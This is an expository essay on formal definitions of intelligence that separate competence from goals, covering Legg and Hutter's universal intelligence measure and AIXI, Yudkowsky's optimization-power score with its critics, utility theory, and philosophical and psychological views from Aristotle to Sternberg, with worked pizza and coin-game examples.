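# Defining Intelligence by Success at Goals, and Measuring Competence Apart from Ends

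## Competence, ends and the question of a goal-free measure

Most formal definitions of intelligence measure success. An agent counts as more intelligent the better it reaches a goal, or the more goals it can reach, and the definitions part ways over which goals to include and who picks them. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." (They also built a formula on it, which adds up success over every environment that a computer could simulate.)

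Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six rival definitions, including IQ scores and reward optimization, and reports that no definition has won wide agreement. Following the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, Chen treats a definition of intelligence as an exact replacement for a loose everyday word. Such a replacement can be more or less useful to science, but it makes little sense to ask whether it is true. Legg and Hutter concede much the same about their own definition.

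An obvious difficulty with defining intelligence by success is that success is always relative to a goal. If two people want opposite things, the same result is a success for one and a failure for the other. A score for intelligence therefore seems meaningless without a goal, yet people call one system "more capable" than another without mentioning one.

### Agents, ends and competence

The *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, and the *environment* is everything that responds to them. When Alice orders a pizza by phone, she is the agent, and the restaurant, the phone line and the delivery driver make up the environment. She acts by placing her order and giving her address. She observes a voice repeating the order and, later, a box arriving.

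Alice likes pepperoni best, then plain cheese, then pineapple. That ranking is her *preference ordering*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines as the ordering generated by an agent's preferences between pairs of options. A *utility function* represents the ranking with numbers. Suppose Alice is indifferent between plain cheese for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of pepperoni and a 30% chance of pineapple. If pineapple is 0 and pepperoni is 1, cheese must be 0.7, the average value of the gamble. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, devised the formal tools for this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in their approach the preferences are basic and the numbers only reflect them. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so 20 for pineapple, 90 for cheese and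 120 for pepperoni would describe Alice's preferences equally well.

*Reward* is a signal that the agent receives. Suppose Alice has a robot place the order, and when she opens the box she presses a button that sends the robot a reward of 1, 0.7 or 0. The robot can learn to get her pepperoni without knowing anything about her tastes in advance. Her utility function describes what she wants, and the reward gives the robot information about it.

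An agent's *ends* are what it pursues for its own sake, and its *competence* is how well it achieves a given end. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Alice likes pepperoni pizza and dislikes pineapple, while her friend Bob has the opposite tastes. A pineapple pizza at the door suggests failure if Alice ordered it and success if Bob did, so someone who sees only the pizza cannot judge either one's competence.

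### Three things "more capable" can mean

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a game in which someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses, before they settle, whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up. The player wins both coins if the guess is right and nothing otherwise. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time and no heads a quarter of the time, so a player who always guesses 1 averages 50 cents a round, while one who always guesses 0 averages 25.

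In a second version, which is not in their paper, only wrong guesses pay. The player who always guesses 1 still averages 50 cents, because half of those guesses are wrong, while the player who always guesses 0 rises to 75 cents. A learner also plays, trying each guess for a while and then sticking with the one that pays best. The learner's figures below are for the long run and ignore what it loses while experimenting.

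| Player | Right guesses pay | Wrong guesses pay | Average, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses 1 | 50¢ | 50¢ | 50¢ |
| Always guesses 0 | 25¢ | 75¢ | 50¢ |
| Learner | 50¢ | 75¢ | 62.5¢ |

"This player is better" can be a claim about a stated goal, such as that always guessing 1 beats always guessing 0 at the ordinary game. It can also be a claim about a weighted average over several goals. If the ordinary and reversed games have equal weights, the two stubborn players tie. If the reversed game has slightly more than half the weight, the player who always guesses 0 comes out ahead, although neither player has changed. Finally, it can be a claim that one player is simply more capable, without reference to any goal or weights. The learner looks like a good candidate because it does at least as well as the others under both payout rules, but there are endlessly many other rules.

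These claims are easy to confuse. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was extremely good at a stated goal, but Legg and Hutter point out that a change to the rules of chess would have made it useless without human help, while Garry Kasparov would still have been a formidable player. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) finds the ambiguity in Legg and Hutter's own definition of intelligence, where "achieving goals" emphasizes skill at particular tasks and "in a wide range of environments" emphasizes generality. Many definitions include only one of the two.

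Even for a stated goal such as collecting reward, which of two agents is better can depend on when the counting stops or on how much less later rewards are worth. Legg and Hutter imagine one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, and another that explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds, the first agent leads by about 90 to 36. The second catches up around round 640, and after 1,000 rounds it leads by about 936 to 900.

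Averaging success across different goals also requires a common unit. The coin game pays everybody in cents, but pizzas and chess games share no unit, and utility functions do not supply one because their zeros and units are arbitrary. Anyone who averages over both has to decide how much a perfect pizza counts relative to a won game.

### Getting an agent to take up a goal

To measure how well an agent does at many goals, a tester must get it to pursue them. The designer can build in a goal, but Legg and Hutter note that each agent then has only one. The tester can also explain the goal in words, which works for people but not for dogs and cats. In 2007, Legg and Hutter did not want to assume that a machine would understand, though people now routinely give language models goals in typed requests. Legg and Hutter chose to use reward instead. The agent always tries to collect as much reward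 as possible, so in a narrow sense its goal never changes, but the tester can decide what earns the reward. Similarly, a dog that only ever wants treats can learn a great variety of tricks because its trainer decides which ones earn them.

When an agent's ends are fixed, testing it on a different goal mixes up its skill with its willingness to pursue that goal. The chess program Stockfish plays better than any human, but if players were scored on how fast they could get their own king checkmated, it would do worse than a child who understood the instruction, because it would still try to win. The low score would be correct for that goal, but it would be no evidence of how well Stockfish can work out the consequences of chess moves.

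People can also do badly on a test because they are unwilling to do it. The psychologist Robert Sternberg (2019), in *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence*, recounts Luria's studies of peasants in Soviet Asia, who did badly on problems about imaginary situations. Sternberg thinks they rejected the tasks as silly. If so, a tester who assumed they were cooperating would have recorded a refusal as an inability.

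Reward does not remove the difficulty entirely. Legg and Hutter admit that it confounds solving a task with finding out what the task is. An animal that fails may have been unable to do the task, or may never have worked out what it was being rewarded for. The testers' habits also influence the tests. Rats learn some relationships much more easily through smell than through other senses, and a human who designs tests around sight could miss that.

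There is also some doubt about whether reward can express every goal. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximizing the expected total of a single number received over time. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling and colleagues, 2022) works out what must be true of goals for the hypothesis to hold, whether the goals are the agent's own or its designer's, but neither confirms nor refutes it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws attention to what a single number leaves out. A person might find two careers incomparable, with neither better and the two not equally good, or might hold that no sum of money makes up for a betrayal. Reward cannot represent either attitude, so a test based on reward limits whose ends it can handle before it measures anyone's competence.

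### From Aristotle to Sternberg

The idea of skill that serves any end is old. In Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes cleverness as the ability to reach whatever target we set ourselves. It deserves praise if the target is noble and is mere ruthlessness if the target is bad. He distinguishes cleverness from prudence, which requires both cleverness and goodness because, he argues, wickedness makes people mistaken about the starting points of action, and so about what to aim at.

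David Hume denied this in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature*. He held that reason discovers what is true and what causes what, while the passions supply the aims, and reason is only their "slave". A desire can be unreasonable in just two ways: it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or the person chooses means that are not enough for the end. Without one of these faults, even a man's desire to see the whole world destroyed rather than have his finger scratched is not unreasonable. Both faults are errors of judgment, so one can criticize a person's thinking without criticizing their wishes. But Hume was explaining what moves people to act, not proposing a measure. His argument does not show that anyone could grade the thinking without knowing the wishes, and the second fault suggests that they could not, since means can only be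 insufficient for a particular end.

Twentieth-century psychologists mostly kept the idea that intelligence is a means to ends but disagreed, often tacitly, about the ends. In Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions, J. P. Das defines intelligence as the ability to plan and structure behavior "with an end in view", whatever that end is. Cyril Burt treats it as an intellectual quality, not an emotional or moral one, and tries to exclude a child's zeal and industry from the measurement. Howard Gardner defines it as the ability to solve problems or make products that some culture values, so the culture determines which ends count. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon refer to the ends of the system itself.

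Some definitions of intelligence mention no goal. Lewis Terman, who developed the Stanford-Binet test, defined it as the ability to think abstractly. Legg and Hutter respond to definitions that list such abilities by arguing that reasoning, learning and the rest matter because they help an agent reach goals, and that intelligence is their combined effect. They allow that an agent pursuing no goal might be intelligent in the abstract, but add that its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. This is a reason to measure something else, but it doesn't show that Terman was wrong.

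Sternberg, who has changed his standard of success more than once, defines intelligence in *Cultural Explorations of Human Intelligence Around the World* (2002) as the ability to succeed in life by one's personal standards, within one's sociocultural context. He based this partly on a study of 85 children near Kisumu in Kenya, who used herbal medicines about once a week. Their knowledge of these medicines did not correlate with their scores on an abstract reasoning test, and it correlated negatively with their scores on vocabulary tests. Sternberg's team suggested that families who expected their children to farm taught them local knowledge and placed little value on schooling. One small sample cannot establish that, and Sternberg acknowledges other possible explanations. But it is a plausible case of children doing badly on the tests while doing well by the standard their families cared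 about.

Judging intelligence only by a person's own goals has proved hard to do consistently. Sternberg (2005), in *The Theory of Successful Intelligence*, holds that an assessment should not focus on which goal a person has chosen, but says in the same sentence that it should ask whether the person has chosen "a worthwhile set of goals", which someone then has to decide. In 2019 Sternberg published two versions of the theory that differ on whose goals count. *The Augmented Theory of Successful Intelligence* (2019) still concerns a person's own goals. The theory of adaptive intelligence sets biological survival as the goal for everybody, so people with high IQs who invent species-threatening technology may count as unintelligent. Survival is an awkward standard too, because cockroaches have survived for roughly 300 million years. Sternberg ranks them lower by also counting the ability to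 reshape one's environment or find a new one, which looks rather like adjusting the criterion to fit a ranking he already believed in.

### Why it matters whether the two come apart

In many arguments about advanced AI, a system's capability grows independently of its values, which are left open. The best-known version is the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Yudkowsky and Soares support this picture by dividing the work of intelligence into prediction and steering. Prediction, they argue, has an objective score. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain is 80% likely. If the score is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, an honest forecast scores 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average, while claiming certainty of rain scores 0.8. (Their page gives 0.64 for the honest forecast because it omits the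 second term, but the conclusion is the same.) Scoring by the *logarithm* of that probability removes the incentive to exaggerate, because a forecaster who claims certainty and is wrong even once scores minus infinity. Good predictors with the same information therefore tend to agree, but good steerers can aim for different outcomes, like two skilled generals on opposite sides of a war.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an essay on the site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky had drawn the stronger conclusion that once a system's capabilities start to generalize, they generalize further than its alignment, meaning the match between its aims and those its makers intended. He argues that false beliefs get corrected because predictions based on them fail, but nothing comparable corrects a utility function that fits the training cases and goes wrong elsewhere. His example is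 human evolution, in which natural selection shaped people for reproductive success alone, yet they went on to land on the Moon and invent contraception.

Showing that something can be capable while pursuing the wrong aim requires a measure of capability that does not already count pursuing the wrong aim as a failure. By the standard of reproductive success, the Moon landings were a pointless expense. They look like a triumph of capability only by some other standard, which the argument does not specify. Measuring prediction solves this problem only partly, at best. The logarithmic score is objective once the questions are set, but if one forecaster is better on the weather and another on share prices, their ranking depends on how heavily each subject is weighted. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that good prediction itself requires steering, since somebody has to plan the experiments.

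On the other side, they note that an instructor can teach a person to drive without knowing where that person will want to go, so some driving skill seems not to depend on the destination. This leaves open whether "more capable" can mean anything independent of whose standard of success is used and, if it cannot, how much of the standard people must agree on before they can compare two agents.

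## Optimization power: how small a target an agent hits

In 2008, Yudkowsky proposed a score that takes an agent's goal as given and measures how small a target the agent hits, which might allow comparisons across goals. He started from the rarity of good outcomes. *Optimization* (2008) gives the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Almost no arrangement of those atoms is a car, and even shuffling the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always make the car worse, so the Corolla's designers hit a very small target.

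### The formula and its two inputs

To calculate the score, rank the possible outcomes by the agent's preferences. Count those at least as good as the one the agent achieved, including that one, and divide by the number of all outcomes. This fraction is the chance that a blind pick would have done as well. Its negative base-2 logarithm is the agent's *optimization power* in bits:

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}{\text{number of all outcomes}}$$

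Each extra bit halves the size of the target. An outcome in the top half scores at least 1 bit, one in the top quarter at least 2, and a one-in-a-million outcome about 20. The logarithm keeps the numbers manageable. Yudkowsky remarks in his follow-up post, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), that randomly reordering a book's letters would take far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's.

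The formula needs a preference ordering and a *measure* over outcomes, which is a rule for how much each outcome counts. Suppose a restaurant offers 1,000 different pizzas and Alice's robot gets her tenth favorite. Ten pizzas out of 1,000 are at least as good, so the robot scores log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. If Bob's ranking is the reverse of Alice's, 991 pizzas are at least as good for him, and the robot scores about 0.01 bits by his ranking.

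Suppose that Alice's ten favorites are all pepperoni pizzas with different crusts, and the other 990 pizzas are split evenly among nine other types. If we give equal weight to each type instead of each pizza, pepperoni has a tenth of the total weight, and the robot's score falls to log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, even though Alice's ranking and the pizza in the box haven't changed.

| Whose ranking | Every pizza counts equally | Every type counts equally |
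|---|---|---|
| Alice's | 6.6 bits | 3.3 bits |
| Bob's | 0.01 bits | 0.14 bits |

The score is never negative, and a score of zero does not mean that the agent did nothing. Picking one of the 1,000 pizzas at random would score about 1.4 bits on average, by either Alice's ranking or Bob's, so the robot did much worse than chance by Bob's ranking.

Yudkowsky intended the score to depend on both inputs. He describes the score as how surprised you would be by so good an outcome if you thought nothing was optimizing for it. When the ranking is unknown, he suggests inferring it from the agent's behavior, but this creates other problems.

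### Defaults in place of counting, utilities in place of ranks

An obvious way to settle whether pizzas or types should count equally is to ask what would have happened without the robot. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (mattmacdermott, 2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, replaces counting with a *default distribution*, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. The score is the negative logarithm of the default probability of an outcome at least as good as the one the agent achieved. This measure also works when there are infinitely many outcomes.

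But somebody has to choose the default, because "without the robot" could mean different things. If Alice would otherwise have phoned the restaurant herself and got one of her ten favorites nine times out of ten, the robot scores only 0.15 bits. If nobody would have phoned, and one of those pizzas turns up by mistake one evening in a million, the robot scores 20 bits.

When an action's result depends partly on chance, mattmacdermott averages the bits over the possible outcomes. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) explains why a step like this is necessary. If one agent gets either the best or the third-best outcome, and another gets either the second-best or the fourth-best, a ranking alone may not settle which does better on average, so one has to put numbers on the outcomes. Bits provide numbers, but they measure how rare the outcomes are, which may not be what the agent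 cares about.

Alice likes a gamble with a 70% chance of pepperoni pizza and a 30% chance of pineapple exactly as much as plain cheese. If the three pizzas are equally likely by default, pepperoni scores 1.58 bits, cheese 0.58 and pineapple 0. The gamble therefore averages 1.11 bits, nearly twice as much as the cheese.

Mattmacdermott's version puts Alice's utilities into the formula instead. It measures every utility from the worst outcome upwards, then takes the share of the default expected utility that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The score is the negative logarithm of that share, and it doesn't change if someone rescales Alice's utilities or moves their zero. This version was meant to give more credit for the second-best of three outcomes when it is nearly as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst.

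Unfortunately, the formula does not do this. The worst outcome contributes nothing to the total, so the other two always supply all of it, and the second-best scores 0 bits however good it is. The score also depends on outcomes that cannot happen. Add to the list a poisoned pizza with a utility of −1,000 and no chance of arriving, and pepperoni goes from 0.77 bits to 1.58 and cheese from 0 to 0.58. These are almost exactly the scores that the ranks gave. (Mattmacdermott noticed this sensitivity but thought that it would push the score down towards zero. It pushes the score up.)

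Mattmacdermott also reviews an approach by John Wentworth, who turns a utility function into a probability distribution and measures in bits how well an action's results fit it. The difference in bits between two actions then equals the difference in their expected utility. Getting pepperoni instead of cheese is worth 0.3 bits if Alice's utilities are on a scale from 0 to 1, but 30 bits on an equally valid scale where pepperoni is 120 and cheese is 90.

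The trouble has a general cause. If a gamble's score is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' scores, and the score always ranks gambles as Alice does, then by von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem it is her utility function, with some choice of zero and unit. The default can supply the zero, but somebody still has to choose the unit.

The same choice appears in a recent model that treats optimizing power as an input. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) starts with a probability distribution over states of the world and a number *k* for the agent's power. When *k* is zero, the distribution doesn't change, and as *k* grows, the probability concentrates on the states the agent values most. In one version, the agent multiplies each state's probability by *e* to the power of *k* times the state's value, then rescales so the probabilities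 sum to 1. Doubling all the values has the same effect as doubling *k*, so *k* means nothing until someone fixes the scale of the values. In their finite-world model, Cross and colleagues set the worst imaginable outcome at 0 and the best at 1.

### Rare, good and difficult

In *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), Stuart Armstrong objected that the score measures how hard a solution is to find, not how good it is. An AI might find a solution that scores ten thousand bits higher than the best human one, but Armstrong sees nothing to fear if it is only slightly better. He also complained that the usual explanation, in terms of how many random tries it would take to do as well, does not define a random try, which again raises the problem of choosing a measure.

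Several commenters replied that the first complaint describes a strength of the score. Suppose that half of all solutions give at least a 99% chance of success. One bit is enough to find one of these, and another hundred bits can raise the chance by at most one percentage point. This is a good defense of the score as a measure of difficulty, but not as a measure of how much an agent can change things. Yudkowsky himself imagines a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. If both positions were equally likely, someone who sets it correctly has exerted only one bit.

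It is also doubtful that the score measures difficulty. Another commenter on Armstrong's post compares subtraction with finding values that make a complicated logical formula true, a problem with no known efficient general method. One can choose the two tasks so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either. A pocket calculator that does the subtraction then scores as highly as a machine that could solve any such formula.

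A commenter named Toby made a similar point under Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008). Suppose the task is to output ten million binary digits in which no two neighbors differ. Only two sequences qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success scores 9,999,999 bits, though a few lines of code can do it. Many more sequences would make a pleasant song as an MP3 file, so writing the song scores fewer bits. Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy because a person sees the short program at once. It really would be harder than the song for someone who made random attempts and learned only whether each had succeeded. He concluded that human impressions of difficulty are more complicated, and that one would have to build them out of optimization power. His answer is consistent, but it means that the score measures difficulty for an agent that guesses blindly, which few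 agents of interest do.

### Effort, luck and advantages

The formula leaves out time and computing power. A commenter on *Optimization* pointed out that, with unlimited amounts of both, the best method is usually to try everything. Yudkowsky answered by distinguishing optimization power from intelligence, which he called *efficient* optimization. He suggested measuring intelligence by dividing the bits of optimization power by the resources used.

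The economist Robin Hanson objected that simply dividing optimization power by resources makes little sense, and Yudkowsky came to agree that it was naive. Yudkowsky imagined one mind that achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another that achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratio is the same, but he thought the second mind was probably much better designed. A comparison with blind search supports his view. Keeping the best of a trillion random tries yields about 40 bits, and doubling the number of tries adds only one more. If each try takes one operation, the first mind has done no better than guessing, while the second has found something that guessing would need about a trillion trillion tries to match. Yudkowsky allowed that he might have to settle for a partial ordering, in which one mind ranks above another if it does better with the same resources, and some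 pairs have no ranking.

In the comments on his post, Armstrong argued that the score already includes resource limits if one applies it to a whole system, with its hardware and its deadline. An AI that someone will destroy in a year gains nothing from a search that would take ten years. But the score then belongs to the system in its circumstances, so the same program may get a different score on a faster machine.

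The score also rates a single result, which may be luck. A person who wins a lottery at odds of one in 17 million scores 24 bits. Averaging over the possible outcomes corrects for this luck, since nearly every other ticket scores nothing, but a high average in one domain still isn't general ability. Yudkowsky made this point to Hanson, and defined intelligence as efficient *cross-domain* optimization. Measuring that requires combining scores from different domains, for instance by averaging over many environments, which again requires weights.

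Hanson's other objection was that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. Similarly, a commenter on *Optimization* named Will wrote that he might build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but on a desert island he could perhaps make a litter. His skill is the same in both places. Yudkowsky accepted this. It was partly why he spoke of "optimization processes" rather than optimizers, because a nuclear power plant is the work of an economy and a history of science as well as of the people who build it. One could separate Will's skill from his surroundings by taking as the default whatever an ordinary person would have built in the same workshop, but the score would then depend on who counts as ordinary.

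### What two scores in bits have in common

Yudkowsky wanted to compare minds with different utility functions, and his formula allows this in a narrow case. Suppose Alice's robot gets her tenth favorite of the 1,000 pizzas, and Bob's robot, ordering from the same menu, gets his hundredth favorite. If every pizza counts equally, the robots score 6.6 and 3.3 bits. Nobody has to decide whether pepperoni is better than pineapple, or how much Alice's pleasure matters compared with Bob's. We could not make this comparison from utilities alone, because Alice's and Bob's utilities have no common unit.

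Outside such cases, scores on different tasks aren't comparable, even though all are measured in bits. If Toby's task asked for twenty million digits instead of ten million, the same short program would score twice as much. A chess program's score depends on whether the outcomes are whole games, final positions or just wins, draws and losses, and nothing about chess or pizza determines which of these to compare with a menu of 1,000 items. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) complains that the definition doesn't help track the pace of AI development. Yudkowsky had offered the formula only as an ideal for rougher measures to approximate, and wrote that nobody can calculate exact scores for most real problems.

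Even when both robots choose from the same menu, the formula puts their scores in a common unit by treating equal positions in the two rankings as equal achievements. Alice's robot scores twice as many bits as Bob's even if she finds everything below her fifth favorite barely edible and he would happily eat any of his top three hundred.

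## Universal intelligence: success averaged over all computable environments

Yudkowsky's score rates an agent on one goal at a time. A year earlier, Legg and Hutter had published a formula that combines an agent's success at infinitely many goals into one number, using fixed weights. They call this number the agent's *universal intelligence* and write it as Υ, the Greek letter upsilon.

The formula makes Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition precise. To justify that sentence, they rely mainly on ten of the many definitions they had surveyed, most of them by psychologists. All ten describe somebody dealing with an outside situation, so the definition needs an agent and an environment. Several mention success or profit, which implies a goal. Many also stress learning and adapting, which would be unnecessary if the agent knew in advance what it would face, so the definition needs a range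 of environments. The agreement among the ten is weaker evidence than it seems, because Legg and Hutter picked them for taking a similar view.

### The goal inside the environment

In each cycle of Legg and Hutter's model, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The agent, written π, is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, given everything that has happened so far. The environment, μ, is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. The model doesn't restrict how the agent works inside, so the agent could be a program or a person pressing buttons.

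The environment gives the rewards, so a full description of the environment also specifies the goal. A coin game that rewards right guesses is a different environment from one that rewards wrong guesses, even if both use the same coins. Achieving many goals therefore means doing well in many environments.

The next step is to measure how well an agent does in one environment. Simply adding up its rewards forever could give infinity for good and bad agents alike. The usual solution is to discount later rewards, for example by multiplying them by 0.95 for each cycle of delay. But an agent with that discount rate hardly plans more than 20 cycles ahead, and whatever rate one chooses, some task requires more foresight. Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition instead of a different one for each rate, so they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The agent's value in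 an environment is then the total reward it can expect:

$$V_\mu^\pi = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

With this cap, the environment also determines how reward is divided between early and late cycles. One environment might offer half of its reward in the first cycle and a quarter in the second, so a slow learner misses most of it. Another might offer nothing until the thousandth cycle. Whether a quick agent scores higher overall than a patient one depends on how heavily each kind of environment is weighted.

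### Simple environments count more

Legg and Hutter include every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. These environments can involve chance, since a computer can calculate the odds of a fair coin toss even though it cannot predict the result. There are infinitely many such environments, so they cannot all have the same positive weight, because the weights would add up to infinity.

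The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence is the best one. IQ tests already rely on it. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight so that their measure rewards agents, on average, for preferring the simpler pattern.

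An agent that applies the principle correctly can still fail. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Every "yes" wins the note until the thirteenth, when he shoots anyone who says "yes". Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say "no" and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard "yes" as the intelligent answer, because it was the most likely to succeed given what the player knew. Averaging over many environments keeps such lucky results from dominating the score.

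The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an environment, K(μ), is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, the *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself. Complexity in this sense is different from difficulty, since a complex environment could give the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

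Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, since each bit has two possible values. The weight is therefore 2 to the power of −K(μ), and universal intelligence is the weighted sum over the set E of all the admitted environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 6 bits. Agent A earns 0.4 in the simplest and 0.9 in each of the other two, while agent B earns 0.8 in the simplest and 0.2 in each of the others.

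| Complexity | Weight | A's reward | Adds to A's score | B's reward | Adds to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 0.2500 | 0.4 | 0.100 | 0.8 | 0.200 |
| 4 bits | 0.0625 | 0.9 | 0.056 | 0.2 | 0.013 |
| 6 bits | 0.0156 | 0.9 | 0.014 | 0.2 | 0.003 |
| **Total** | | | **0.170** | | **0.216** |

A earns more than four times as much as B in two of the three environments, but B ranks higher because the simplest environment has about three quarters of the total weight. With equal weights, A would win by an average of 0.73 to 0.40. A would also win, by 0.120 to 0.116, if the simplest environment took 3 bits to describe instead of 2. A different reference machine could easily make that difference.

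### From random choices to AIXI

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no method can find the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Hutter instead argue informally about how various agents would rank.

An agent that acts at random scores lowest, apart from agents that try to do badly. It still scores above zero, because some environments give reward regardless of what the agent does. Deep Blue does very well at chess, but its rules are complex enough that this adds almost nothing to Deep Blue's score. If the shortest description of those rules were 1,000 bits long, a perfect record would add about 10⁻³⁰¹. In every other environment, Deep Blue misses even trivial patterns because it can only play chess.

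A very basic learner therefore outranks it. This learner keeps a table of the rewards that have followed each action after each observation. It takes the most promising action 90% of the time and a random one otherwise. Legg and Hutter also describe environments this learner cannot handle. One gives a reward only when the agent's action differs from its previous action. The basic learner keeps no record of its previous action, so it cannot learn to alternate, but a version with a longer memory can.

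Another environment is a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward in every cycle. Climbing gives no reward, but sliding down in the next cycle gives a much larger one. An agent that always climbs receives more than five times as much total reward as one that always rests. Both table learners consider only the next reward, so they mostly rest, while a planner that adds up the next two rewards will climb. Legg and Hutter conclude that the planner has the highest Υ of these agents, followed by the learner with the longer memory and then the basic one. This seems plausible, but they don't prove it. A bigger table takes longer to fill, so a longer memory can be a handicap in environments that give most of their reward early.

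The agent with the highest possible score is *AIXI*, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI starts with no information about which environment it is in, so it gives each one the weight 2⁻ᴷ. As observations and rewards arrive, it shifts weight towards the environments that predicted them best. In each cycle, it calculates the expected total reward of every possible course of action and takes the first step of the best one. No agent can score higher than AIXI because Υ averages an agent's expected reward over all the environments using the same starting weights.

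AIXI gets the top score on Υ because Legg and Hutter derived Υ from a ranking of agents that Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equations. That score is therefore not independent evidence that Υ measures intelligence. No computer can run AIXI, since doing so would require knowing the complexity of every environment.

Legg and Hutter did not know where humans would rank. People should be able to exploit very simple patterns, but much of the brain is specialized for processing information from the human senses. Legg and Hutter wondered whether some learning algorithms might score about as well as humans.

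### What "unbiased" covers

Legg and Hutter describe their measure as unbiased. An ordinary intelligence test reflects its designers' culture and values, because they choose which problems to include and how much each one counts. Υ includes every computable environment and sets each one's weight by its complexity. Every general model of computation proposed so far can compute the same things, so the idea of computation does not seem to belong to any particular culture or species. Legg and Hutter admit that the choice of reference machine brings back some bias.

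This is a good argument that Υ does not favor human skills, but Υ is still not neutral between goals. A goal counts for more if a short program can check whether the agent has achieved it. A program that rewards an agent for repeating the same action needs only a few symbols, while one that rewards it for writing a moving letter would be enormous, so even a vast difference in how well two agents write letters would hardly affect their scores.

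According to the "no free lunch" theorem, all search methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. Edmonds took this to mean that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem doesn't apply because they weight environments unequally. They are right, but this means that one agent can be more intelligent than another in their sense only because some environments count more than others.

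Other critics object that good performance doesn't prove intelligence or understanding. Ned Block imagined a machine that converses like a person by looking up every answer in a huge table, and John Searle argued that a system could seem intelligent without understanding anything. Legg and Hutter reply that they care only how well an agent works. They argue that if understanding improves performance in some environment, that improvement already counts toward Υ, and if it makes no measurable difference, it has no practical importance. They say the same about consciousness and emotions.

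They leave out computing resources for a similar reason. They argue that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, object that two agents that choose the same actions get the same Υ even if one needs infinitely more computation and would never act in practice. Many researchers seem to share their concern. Chen cites a 2018 survey in which 56% of the experts agreed with Pei Wang's definition, the most popular of nine. Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources.

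Legg and Hutter also defend the assumption that environments are computable. Some physical systems are extremely hard to simulate, but no known law of physics, including quantum theory, is impossible to compute in principle. The most common criticism of their definition was that it was obviously wrong. One of them chased a critic who said this out of a conference center and down the street, begging for an explanation, but did not get one.

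### Algorithmic IQ

*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) outlines a test based on Υ that would run an agent in a large sample of simulated environments and combine the results. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, built such a test and called it the *Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient*, or AIQ. They generate random programs in BF, a programming language with eight instructions, and use each program as an environment. Short programs come up more often, so simple environments already have more influence, and the score is just the average reward.

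This method avoids calculating complexity. For the C-test, an earlier test that used sequences of letters, finding the complexity of one 15-symbol program required running more than two trillion programs.

In each cycle, the program reads the agent's action and produces an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. Legg and Veness discard any program that needs more than 1,000 steps in a cycle, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever finish. They also replace the cap on total reward with episodes of a fixed length. They run each program twice, the second time with the sign of every reward reversed, so an agent that acts at random scores zero on average.

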